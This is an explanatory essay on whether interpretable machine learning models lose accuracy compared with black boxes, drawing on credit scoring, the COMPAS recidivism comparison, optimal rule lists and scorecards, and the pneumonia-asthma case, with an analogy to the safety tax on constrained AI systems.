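# Interpretable models versus black boxes, and what their rivalry implies for safety-constrained AI

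## What is being compared, and why AI safety researchers should care

In machine learning, an interpretable model is a predictive model whose builders have restricted its form so that people can follow how it reaches each prediction. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Both kinds are used to predict such things as whether a borrower will default, a defendant will be arrested again or a patient will fall ill. For about twenty-five years, statisticians and computer scientists have argued over whether interpretable models have to be less accurate. The argument is mostly about tabular data, which has one row per case (a loan applicant, say) and one column per recorded feature (such as income or missed payments). AI safety researchers face a similar question about much larger systems, namely whether systems that people can check can compete with systems they can't.

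### One loan application, two models

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses about 10,000 real applications for home equity credit lines, each with 23 features, to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments at some point in the first two years. One feature is an "external risk estimate", where a higher number means a safer borrower. The model converts this estimate into risk points. It adds 0.768 points if the estimate is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 if it is below 71 and another 0.782 if it is below 64, and it subtracts 1.094 for every applicant with a recorded value. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds and gets 1.799 points. With an estimate of 73, the same applicant would get 0.269.

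Points from related features add up to a subscale score, and the subscale scores combine into the overall risk. A loan officer could redo the whole computation with a calculator. She could also check that none of the four threshold amounts is negative, which means a better estimate can never make any applicant look riskier. Lenders have long used simpler tables of this sort, called scorecards.

The same application could instead go through a boosted ensemble, a model that adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. One tree might check whether the estimate is below 64 and whether the applicant has paid late in the past year, then nudge the score up a little. Another might combine the estimate with the age of the credit file. The number 33 could matter in dozens of trees, each time together with something else, so no single line shows how much it lowered the applicant's score.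 *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) points out that the lender has no table of coefficients to give a regulator. Anyone with access to the model can print out every tree, but reading them all would not do much to explain the score.

Complexity can make a model more accurate. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a conventional scorecard gives the same value to using 85 percent of one's available credit in a fifteen-year file without a missed payment as in a two-year file with recent past-due accounts. Boosted trees can treat the two files differently, and they will be more accurate if that difference predicts default.

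If the lender turns the applicant down, somebody has to work out why. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 percent of his available revolving credit. When he was compared with a broad sample of applicants near the passing mark, the delinquency accounted for the largest part of his shortfall. When he was compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like his own, and who used 27 percent of their credit on average, his credit use accounted for the largest part. The main reason for the refusal changed even though the applicant and the model were the same. This can happen with a scorecard as well as with tree models, since a reason for refusal always depends on a comparison with somebody. But the scorecard's points are the same whichever comparison the lender picks, and the applicant can check the subtraction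 that produced the reason.

### Secret models, complicated models and explanations after the fact

According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Both reasons often apply, but either can apply alone. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret, but Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would be interpretable if the company published it. A bank's analysts can see every number in a boosted ensemble they built, but they still cannot understand it, and publishing it would not make it interpretable.

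A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after training, of why a black box gave a prediction. Much of the work called "explainable AI" produces explanations of this kind. One popular tool, SHAP, divides a prediction among the features by adding them one at a time, recording how much each changes the output, and averaging over the possible orders. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that researchers increasingly pair tree ensembles with SHAP. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes interpretability, which concerns how a model functions internally, from explainability, which concerns why it made a particular decision. In an interpretable-by-design model, the same computation shows both, whereas a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model's computation and may not match it.

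### The model families

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A scorecard does much the same with a table of points, often whole numbers, that a person can add up by hand. Rudin traces scorecards to a 1928 parole model, which gave people points for being a "ne'er do well".

A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a chain of yes/no questions and assigns each group a prediction. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) recalls showing a room of Colorado judges a tree he grew to study delays in criminal trials. One of its splits identified District N as slow. As he left, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

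A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up one curve per feature, so an analyst can plot each feature's effect. It is much more flexible than logistic regression, where the score must rise or fall in a straight line with each feature, such as age. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, knows of no criminal justice or healthcare model where a straight line in age is appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for example, should fall with age and then level off, and a GAM can fit that shape. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves by boosting and includes a few terms for pairs of features. People can follow all of these models as long as they stay small, but a tree with 200 conditions is no easier to read than a page of source code.

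Other families give up on being readable. A random forest grows 50, 100 or more trees on randomly varied versions of the data and takes a majority vote. Gradient-boosted trees work in sequence, each small tree fitting the errors left by the trees before it. *PDx* (2025), which applies the method to digital lending, gives the update rule:

new prediction = old prediction + η × output of the new tree

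Here η is the learning rate, usually a small fraction, so each tree corrects only part of the remaining error. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function after each layer, so later layers work on combinations of combinations of the features. Using a network with many layers is called deep learning.

### Measuring accuracy

Most comparisons between these families use a score called AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

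Suppose a model gave risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to two past borrowers who defaulted, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who repaid. Of the six possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the defaulter has the higher score in all but one, where the defaulter scored 0.4 and the repayer 0.6. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUC uses only the order of the scores, not their size. If every score were halved, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the predicted risks would be completely different, which would matter to a lender who sets interest rates by them. AUC also depends on the mix of cases. If we add four people with spotless records who all score 0.05 and all repay, thirteen of the fourteen pairs are in the right order and the AUC rises to 0.93, though the model is no better at separating the difficult cases. *Interpretable Machine Learning*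 (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from fertility medicine, where a sample full of obvious cases inflated the reported figure. An AUC of 0.80 on one dataset and 0.85 on another are therefore very little evidence of which model is better. On the same dataset, a gap of 0.01 means that one model orders one more pair in every hundred correctly.

### What counts as interpretable

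There is no agreed definition. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list the lack of a rigorous one among the field's open problems. Rudin and colleagues think that a single definition may be out of reach, and define an interpretable model as one that obeys a set of constraints, specific to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. In their general formula, training means choosing the model that minimises

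average error + C × interpretability penalty

subject to any hard constraints. The number C sets how much accuracy the builder will trade for readability. Suppose the penalty simply counts the rules in a list and C is 0.01. Then a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error on the training data by at least one percentage point.

The right penalty depends on the task. For tabular data, it usually favors sparsity, meaning that the model uses few features or few rules. Sparsity is useless for photographs, because knowing that an image classifier uses only six pixels wouldn't help anyone understand it. For images, Rudin and colleagues prefer networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of known ones.

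Interpretability also comes in degrees. Rudin reproduces a model near the strict end, a list of three rules for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise it predicts none. A judge could memorise it. Models at the loose end of Rudin's spectrum are only lightly constrained. For example, builders might force a neural network to be monotone in one feature. If that feature is income, they can guarantee only that earning more never counts against an applicant. The network is otherwise as opaque as before.

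Because the definition of "interpretable" is elastic, it is hard to settle whether interpretable models are less accurate than black boxes. Rudin suspects that when Breiman judged simple models inadequate, he meant only linear models and the trees that 1980s algorithms could grow. She counts GAMs and carefully optimised trees as simple too, so they could both be right about the models they meant. A looser definition also makes it easier to show that an "interpretable" model matches a black box's accuracy, but it makes that result less meaningful.

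### The dispute in outline

In 2001 Breiman told fellow statisticians that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, graded random forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction, and advised pursuing accuracy first and understanding afterwards. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched an explainable-AI programme in May 2017 on a similar premise. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe an apparent "inherent tension" between performance and explainability and illustrate it with a graph they call notional. Even so, one of the programme's three strategies was to build better interpretable models. Rudin replied in an article published in 2019 that no data lay behind the graph, that simple models usually do as well as complex ones on data with meaningful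 features, and that people making high-stakes decisions should use simple models instead of explaining black boxes. In 2025 she clarified where this claim applies, writing that enormously complex neural networks dominate vision and language but have made no progress on many problems with noisy outcomes.

### The safety tax

Safety-constrained AI is AI whose developers restrict its design, training or permitted actions so that people can trust or check its behaviour. For example, a company might limit an AI agent to a list of approved actions, or deploy a system only if it has a mathematical guarantee of what the system will do, as advocates of "guaranteed safe AI" propose. The performance, time or money that a developer gives up to meet such a constraint is called the safety tax, or alignment tax. Its size matters because a developer who gives up a lot while competitors give up nothing may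 lose customers to them, or may drop the constraint.

Interpretable models are similar enough to safety-constrained AI to be worth studying. Interpretability restricts a model's design, and people accept the restriction because they want a model they can trust, though Rudin and colleagues stress that it only lets users decide whether to trust the model. Such a restriction can't improve the best possible fit to the training data, because every model it allows was already available without it. The two camps disagree about whether it hurts performance on new cases.

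Accuracy is only part of the comparison, because Rudin and colleagues concede that interpretable models can be much harder to build. The optimisation can be computationally hard, settling what "interpretable" should mean may take several rounds with domain experts, and a readable model tends to expose faults in the data that somebody then has to fix. They reasonably count fixing the data as a benefit, but it still takes time. A lender could match a black box's AUC with an interpretable model and still need more of its analysts' time to build it.

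Interpretable models are an earlier case of a technology that people restricted for the sake of trust and that had to compete with an unrestricted rival. The restriction's effect on accuracy is a separate matter from how many people adopted the restricted version. An interpretable model could be just as accurate and still lose the market, because a company can charge for a secret formula but cannot easily charge for three short rules. A less accurate one could survive because a regulator requires it. The systems also differ greatly. The credit model of Chen and colleagues predicts one outcome from 23 columns, and the lender finds out within two years whether it was right. A general-purpose AI system writes, programs and acts on its own, often where nobody has correct answers to check it against.

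## The case that interpretable models give up nothing

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of interpretable models. Her claim about their accuracy is limited to structured data whose features are meaningful on their own, such as age, prior arrests or missed payments, unlike single pixels in an image. Rudin writes that on such data, once someone has prepared it well, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex classifiers (deep networks, boosted trees, random forests) and simple ones (logistic regression, rule lists). She has worked on healthcare, criminal justice, power grids and lending, and says she has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

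Many papers report that a complex method beats simpler ones, which seems to contradict Rudin's view. She blames publishing incentives in machine learning. Reviewers often reject papers that show little or no gain, so researchers have reason to pick favorable datasets, leave out strong baselines and tune their own method more carefully than the others. She adds that changing an algorithm's settings can affect accuracy more than switching to a different algorithm. Her complaint is fair, but the same incentives apply to people who invent interpretable algorithms, including Rudin's own group.

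Rudin also cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, and replied to Breiman's 2001 article. As Rudin retells it, Hoadley found that his models with 27 to 36 features all did equally well on the test sample. Adding small adjustments for particular segments of borrowers did not improve on the single overall scorecard, which he nicknamed the Fat Scorecard. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had earlier built on the same data. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's algorithm was an exception. Rudin thinks it is the norm, because noisy outcomes let many different models fit about equally well, and some of those are likely to be simple.

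### Manholes in New York

Rudin came to this view through her team's project, begun in 2007, to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The messy data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, cable accounting records going back to the nineteenth century, and results from a new inspection program. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. On any fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent.

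The larger gains came from changing the dataset. The team could show its logistic regression models to the power company's engineers, whose comments helped it find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. It then reprocessed the data and retrained the models. The most accurate final models were sparse and used features developed through this process. Rudin therefore objects to plotting accuracy against interpretability on a fixed dataset, since in a real project the dataset changes after people see the first results. If reading the model leads to a correction worth more than 1 percent, the interpretable project ends up ahead.

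This argument shows that somebody should build an interpretable model along the way, but not that it should be the one in use at the end. Suppose a team's readable model is right 70 percent of the time and a boosted ensemble 71 percent, and reading the first model leads to a data correction that adds three points. The team could train the ensemble on the corrected data too and get 74 percent. This distinction made no difference in the manhole project, because the complex methods were no more accurate to begin with. But Rudin doesn't quantify the improvement in either of her retellings, so it's hard to say how much reading the model helped.

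### Searching for the best short list

According to Rudin, simple models got a poor reputation partly because of how people used to build them. CART, Breiman's 1984 tree algorithm, is greedy. It picks the best single split of the data, then repeats this within each resulting group, and afterwards prunes branches that don't help. It therefore misses splits that look useless at first but would improve the tree two steps later. Rudin writes that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would have given the same accuracy. When a greedy tree predicts badly, nobody can tell whether the algorithm missed a good small tree.

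The alternative is to write down what counts as a good model and then search for the best one. For rule lists, the general formula given earlier becomes

score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where lower is better and λ is the price of a rule. Here are two invented lists, scored at two different prices:

| | Rules | Training error | Score at λ = 0.005 | Score at λ = 0.002 |
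|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 3 | 0.340 | 0.355 | 0.346 |
| Long list | 12 | 0.310 | 0.370 | 0.334 |

The long list's nine extra rules remove three percentage points of error, or a third of a point each. At λ = 0.005 the penalty is half a point per rule, so the short list scores better. The long list scores better at λ = 0.002, where the penalty is a fifth of a point per rule, and the two tie at about 0.0033.

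Finding the list with the lowest score is much harder than scoring a given list. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that finds the lowest-scoring list and proves that no other list scores better. It starts from a set of candidate conditions such as "male and aged 18 to 20". The Florida arrest data discussed below yielded about 122 conditions, enough to make about 211 million ordered lists of four rules. Longer lists are far more numerous, and at λ = 0.005 only those with more than 100 rules can be excluded from the start, because the penalty for their length alone exceeds the error rate of a list with no rules.

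CORELS builds lists from the top down, one rule at a time, and keeps the best complete list so far. The first rule that applies to a case decides that case, so later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes. This lets CORELS discard most beginnings without finishing them. Say the best list so far scores 0.355, and CORELS reaches a two-rule beginning that already gets 35 percent of all cases wrong. With a penalty of 0.005 per rule, that beginning scores at least 0.36, so every list that starts with it is worse than the best so far, and CORELS discards them all. There is also no point in extending a beginning that stands at 0.352, because one more rule would take it to at least 0.357.

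Other shortcuts cut the search further:

- A rule has to classify at least a share λ of the training data correctly, or it costs more than it could save. In the Florida data that means about 31 people.
- Four rules can stand in 24 different orders. CORELS keeps only the best order it has found for each set of rules and drops the rest.
- Some people have identical recorded features but different outcomes. If 100 people look the same in the data and 30 of them were arrested again, any model must get at least 30 of them wrong, so CORELS can count those errors before it has chosen a rule for them.

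The last shortcut, the one for identical people, mattered most on the Florida data. With all the shortcuts on, CORELS took about a minute. Without this one, it ran for more than two hours and filled about 250 gigabytes of memory before Angelino and colleagues stopped it. The full version usually found the best list in about a second and spent the rest of the minute proving that no other list was better.

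The proof is useful because it can show whether poor predictions come from the limits of short lists or from a poor search, which CART leaves open. If the best possible short list still predicts badly, a better search won't help. But the proof covers only the training data and only lists made from the candidate conditions, which in this case had at most two parts each. It also takes longer to compute as lists get longer. On New York police data, where the task was to predict whether a stopped person had a weapon, CORELS took 0.6 seconds at λ = 0.04, 70 seconds at 0.01 and 1,600 seconds at 0.0025, where the best lists had six to ten rules. Optimisation also doesn't always improve results. Rudin mentions a company selling optimised decision trees whose reported results in 2017 were often no better than those of CART, then 33 years old.

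### Three rules against COMPAS

The best-known use of CORELS is a comparison with COMPAS, the secret risk score that American courts use. COMPAS relies on more than 130 factors, many of them from a questionnaire with questions such as "Was one of your parents ever sent to jail or prison?" In 2016 ProPublica argued that the score was racially biased and published its data on people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores before trial in 2013 and 2014.

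Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 records with no missing data to predict who would face a new charge within two years. They split the records into ten parts, trained CORELS on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. CORELS was right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent. This difference is too small to favor either one, since accuracy varied by almost two points from one test part to the next.

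In seven of the ten rounds, the best list had three rules and was nearly identical to the one quoted earlier, which uses only age, sex and prior offences. In the other three rounds, it had four rules. When Angelino and colleagues also removed sex as an input, CORELS found the same two rules every time. These predict a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Their accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS.

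Both models have similarly low accuracy, though. About 46 percent of these people reoffended by this definition, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54 percent of the time. The three-rule model and the 130-factor model each improve on that by about 12 percentage points.

COMPAS isn't a complex model, so this result is no evidence about whether models such as boosted trees are necessary. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand, without any standard machine learning algorithm, and that only secrecy makes it a black box. The test also favored CORELS, because CORELS learned from Broward County's own records while COMPAS came ready-made, and because turning COMPAS's ten-point score into a yes or no throws away information. The comparison does show that courts are paying for a secret formula that predicts no better here than rules a judge could memorise.

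In a more relevant test from the same paper, Angelino and colleagues ran eight other algorithms on the same ten splits, including random forests and AdaBoost, an early form of boosting. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. This is evidence for Rudin's claim, but the test has two problems. The rival algorithms ran at their default settings, without tuning. They also received the same 13 yes/no features that CORELS built its conditions from, with age cut into five bands. A random forest given only the band "26 to 45" can't learn that 27-year-olds are riskier than 44-year-olds. The unavoidable errors on people with identical features also limit the forest exactly as they limit the rule list. The way the researchers prepared the data therefore explains some of the tie.

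The result was less clear on the weapons data, where logistic regression, AdaBoost and a third method found a larger share of the weapons than CORELS did but also raised more false alarms.

Even with equal accuracy, a short list is less prone to data-entry errors. According to Rudin's lecture slides, COMPAS has 137 factors that someone must enter by hand. If each entry has a 1 percent chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75 percent. With three inputs it would be 3 percent. In one case, Glenn Rodriguez lost his bid for parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score. Angelino and colleagues mention that even the Public Safety Assessment, a fully transparent score with only nine factors, has been miscalculated in serious criminal trials, which led to a lawsuit.

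A judge can also see what a short list leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS omits it.

The racial disparity that ProPublica found is also easier to study in the list. Both COMPAS and CORELS wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. Yet CORELS never selected a rule about race, even when Angelino and colleagues made one available. The list uses age and past crimes, and black defendants in this dataset tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, against 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues argue that people can debate fairness properly when everyone can see the rules, though they do not claim that their lists are fair.

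### Scorecards with whole-number points

Rule lists give yes-or-no answers, but doctors often want a level of risk, so they use scorecards. CHADS₂, a typical scorecard, estimates the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A score of 0 means a risk of 1.9 percent and a score of 6 means 18.2 percent. A panel of experts chose the items and the points.

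Analysts who would rather learn the points from data usually fit a logistic regression and round its weights, but rounding can erase features that matter. If four yes/no features have weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6, rounding gives 0, 0, 0 and 2. A patient with only the first three features then goes from 1.2 points of risk to none. Multiplying the weights by 2.5 first would give 1, 1, 1 and 4, but real weights rarely convert to whole numbers so neatly, and rescaling can make the scores match actual risks less closely.

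Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, skip the rounding and look for the best whole-number scorecard directly. They minimise

logistic loss + C × number of features with non-zero points

where every point value has to be a whole number in some small range, for example −5 to 5. Logistic loss punishes confident mistakes. If a patient stays well, a prediction of 60 percent risk costs 0.92 and a prediction of 90 percent costs 2.30. C is the price of using another feature, much like λ for rules.

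The whole-number requirement makes the best scorecard hard to find. If points could take any value and there were no penalty for extra features, the loss would form a smooth bowl, and an algorithm could follow the slope to the bottom. Whole numbers restrict the search to a grid of separate positions. The grid position nearest the bottom isn't necessarily the lowest, because the bowl may be long, narrow and diagonal to the grid. With 20 features and 11 possible values for each, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ scorecards to choose from. Problems of this type are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every instance quickly.

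Ustun and Rudin's algorithm, RiskSLIM, gets around this by searching an approximation of the bowl. At each scorecard it tries, it computes the loss and its slope, which define a flat plane that touches the bowl at that point and lies below it everywhere else. Together, these planes form a faceted floor under the bowl. Searching the floor takes relatively little computation because it doesn't require going back to the patient records. No scorecard can have a lower loss than the lowest point on the floor, so once the best scorecard found so far reaches that level, the algorithm has proved it optimal.

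The standard version of this method gets stuck because each new plane makes the next search harder. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 features, it stalled in the 86th round and still had a poor scorecard after six hours. RiskSLIM divides the grid into regions and temporarily drops the whole-number requirement within each. It adds a plane only when the solution it finds happens to be in whole numbers. On the same data, it came within 10 percent of the optimum in nine minutes and reached it in just under four hours. Ustun and Rudin report that many real datasets take minutes.

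With provably optimal scorecards, an analyst can also measure how much a constraint increases loss. The analyst solves the problem once with ten features allowed and once with five, and the difference in loss is due to the stricter limit. With rounded scorecards, the difference might only reflect bad rounding. This is one of the few places in the dispute where anyone can measure the effect of a readability constraint exactly, although only on training data and only against other scorecards.

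Rudin's favorite example is 2HELPS2B, which RiskSLIM produced to predict seizures in hospital patients from brain-wave recordings. It has six items, five worth one point and one worth two. A score of 0 means a risk below 5 percent, 3 means 50 percent, and 6 or more means about 95 percent. In her slides, Rudin says it is as accurate as black box models and reports a validation on 2,111 patients from several hospitals. A doctor who knows something that isn't in the data can raise or lower the score accordingly.

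Building such a scorecard is harder than it looks. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand, adding, dropping and rounding variables, before RiskSLIM helped him do it. Rudin admits that training a black box is much easier when data are clean and complete, and that many organisations have no analysts who know how to build anything else. She argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That is probably true in an intensive care unit, but it is less convincing for a company that makes thousands of small decisions and doesn't bear the consequences of its mistakes.

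### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company where Hoadley had worked, invited researchers to submit explainable models of credit risk. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to create a black box and explain it afterwards. Her team's entry puts it more mildly, saying that the guidelines asked for explanations but not necessarily for a model that people could understand as a whole.

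That entry was the first version of the credit model described earlier, which turns an external risk estimate into points. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) reasoned that because each feature already meant something, most algorithms would perform about equally well and a black box was unnecessary. Each of the model's ten subscales estimates the probability of default from one to four features. The team trained the subscales both separately and together with the rest of the model, and the results were almost the same.

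Chen and colleagues then compared their model's accuracy with that of other common machine learning methods, averaging over five random 80/20 splits of the data into training and test sets. They found no loss of accuracy. FICO gave their entry a Recognition Prize.

The entry also included short summaries of the model's behavior. For one high-risk applicant, the summary was that the model had predicted high risk for all 700 people in the data whose external risk estimate was below 63 and whose revolving-credit burden was above 73. The algorithm that writes these summaries accepts only rules with no exceptions in the data. So the lender can't give one applicant a reason that didn't count against an earlier applicant in the same position, which can easily happen with explanations of a black box.

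This is better evidence than the COMPAS comparison, because the rivals included real machine learning models and the organisers hadn't set the contest up to favor a simple one. But it is only one dataset, and one of its inputs is an external risk estimate. Judging by its name, that estimate is the output of another risk model, which neither the applicant nor the loan officer can inspect. If so, part of the complexity may have moved into that input, and the simple model could keep up because somebody else had already done the difficult part. Rudin could reply that this is what she means by meaningful features, but then the claim depends heavily on who makes the features and whether anyone can understand them.

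### Learning one curve at a time

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up curves instead of the steps used in the credit model. It learns these curves by boosting, but each small tree can use only one feature, whereas trees in ordinary boosting can use any features.

The algorithm trains on one feature at a time, in rotation. Suppose a hospital wants to use age, blood pressure and heart rate to predict which patients will die. The algorithm starts by assigning everyone the average risk. It then fits a small tree that uses only age to the errors, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the prediction. Next it recomputes the errors and fits a tree that uses only blood pressure, then does the same for heart rate before returning to age. It repeats this cycle thousands of times. At the end it adds up all the age trees to get a single curve for age, and does the same for the other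 features. The trees are then no longer needed, since a prediction is the sum of one value from each curve.

The small steps matter when features are correlated. Older patients may also tend to have low blood pressure, for example. If the first age tree could correct all the error it found, the model would attribute to age risk that is really due to blood pressure. If each tree corrects only, say, 1 percent of the error, nearly all of it remains when the first blood pressure tree is fitted, and the model divides the risk more evenly between the two features.

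After fitting the curves, the algorithm searches for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error and adds the strongest few. Each pair can be drawn as a colored grid, so people can still inspect every part of the model. The tradeoff for this readability is that an EBM can't model effects that depend on three features at once.

### When asthma looked protective

The most famous argument for models like this is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper begins with a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

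Another team member had trained a rule-learning system on the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where they got such good treatment that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But using the rule to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, and the researchers had no way of checking what else it had learned. They decided that the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, accepting a large drop in AUC, nine points, for a model they could interpret.

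Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an EBM-type model and data on 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. Choosing an interpretable model no longer meant less accurate predictions, at least compared with these rivals, because there was now a better kind of interpretable model. Asthma again looked protective, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. This time doctors could see each effect on a graph and delete or redraw it without changing the others.

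Test accuracy would never have revealed the problem. The patients in the test data had received the same special treatment as those in the training data, so a model that treats asthma as protective scores better on them than a model that doesn't. Deleting the asthma term would make the model safer but, if anything, lower its AUC. A black box can therefore gain an advantage in an AUC comparison from a dangerous mistake. The researchers caught the problem from the graph because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. An analyst without that knowledge could have looked at the same graph and seen nothing wrong.

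## The case for accepting black boxes

The doctors in the pneumonia study could remove the asthma effect because they could see it. Defenders of black boxes respond to cases like this in different ways. Some think accuracy matters more than understanding, so hospitals should use the model with the best test results even if nobody can follow it. Others want to keep the black box and explain its predictions afterwards. Some researchers also doubt that people make better decisions when they can read a model. These views don't always go together, since anyone who trusts a model purely because of its test results has little use for explanations.

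### What a forest found in hepatitis data

Breiman supported his claim that accuracy and simplicity conflict by comparing random forests with single decision trees on ten datasets. The forests made fewer errors on all ten. On a letter recognition task the error rate fell from 12.4 to 3.4 percent, but on a diabetes dataset it fell only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent. The single trees came from CART, the greedy algorithm described earlier, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the best possible small tree would have done.

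Breiman also argued that a readable model can mislead people about the world. His biostatistician friends told him that doctors can interpret logistic regression, and he expected doctors to choose interpretability over accuracy. He thought this choice missed the purpose of a model, which is to give accurate information about how the features relate to the outcome.

Breiman's example was a set of records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 features each. Predicting that everybody survives gives an error rate of 20.6 percent. Logistic regression reduced this to 17.4 percent and a random forest to 12.3 percent. The logistic regression's weights suggested that it relied mostly on features 7 and 11. But when Breiman reran it with only those two, its error rate rose to 22.9 percent, which is worse than predicting that everybody survives. To find out what the forest relied on, he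 shuffled the values of one feature at a time among patients that a given tree hadn't seen in training, and measured how much the errors increased. They increased most for features 12 and 17. A forest that used either one alone had an error rate of 14.3 percent.

A doctor who trusted the logistic regression's weights would therefore have learned the wrong lesson about hepatitis. This is a good reason not to trust a model just because it is readable, but a weaker reason to use the forest on patients. Guided by the forest, Breiman also tried a logistic regression with feature 12 alone and got an error rate of 15.7 percent, better than with all 19 features. The forest's error rate was still 3.4 percentage points lower than this very simple model's, but in a dataset of this size that is about five patients. Rudin objects to making final decisions with black boxes, but not to using them during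 development, for example to see how accurate a model could be.

### Hinton's surgeon

By 2017 the accuracy-first view was contentious enough for a public debate at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, as part of a symposium on interpretable machine learning (*Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, 2017). LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, argued that interpretability isn't necessary. Caruana, who led the pneumonia study, disagrees, though he accepts that the most accurate models are usually hard to understand. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, a talk on healthcare and similar uses, he concludes that this limits how accurate a model hospitals can safely use. So people can agree with Breiman about the trade-off and still oppose using black boxes to make decisions about patients.

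In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked his Twitter followers to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90 percent of its patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80 percent. "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" he asked. A ban would mean ten fewer cures for every hundred patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend a preference for interpretable medical AI in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, but they report that some writers think this preference could be a "lethal prejudice".

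Human experts aren't transparent either. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton compares neural networks to people, who can recognise a handwritten digit but can't explain how. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay about Hinton's question, grants that surgeons, too, can only tell us in hindsight why they think they did something.

The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied to Hinton that it matters who the remaining 10 percent are. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients resemble those in the AI surgeon's training data, and the AI cures 95 percent of them but only 70 percent of the other 20. Its overall cure rate is still 90 percent. If the human surgeon cures 80 percent of both groups, those 20 patients are better off with the human. Sending each group to the surgeon with the higher cure rate for that group would cure 92 of the 100.

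This objection applies to averages, though, rather than to black boxes. A hospital can compare the two surgeons' cure rates for each group of patients without understanding how either surgeon works, as long as it has enough patients in each group and knows which groups to compare.

The bigger weakness is that Hinton stipulates the cure rates. A real hospital would have to estimate them from past patients, and Breiman acknowledged that the theory behind his methods assumes that all cases come from the same source. Using a model can break this assumption. If a hospital had let the pneumonia network send patients with asthma home, those patients would have lost the intensive care that made the network's predictions correct.

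### Aspirin and lithium

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his examples. Clinicians prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. If good results can justify prescribing lithium, they should also be able to justify relying on an AI system that is generally right.

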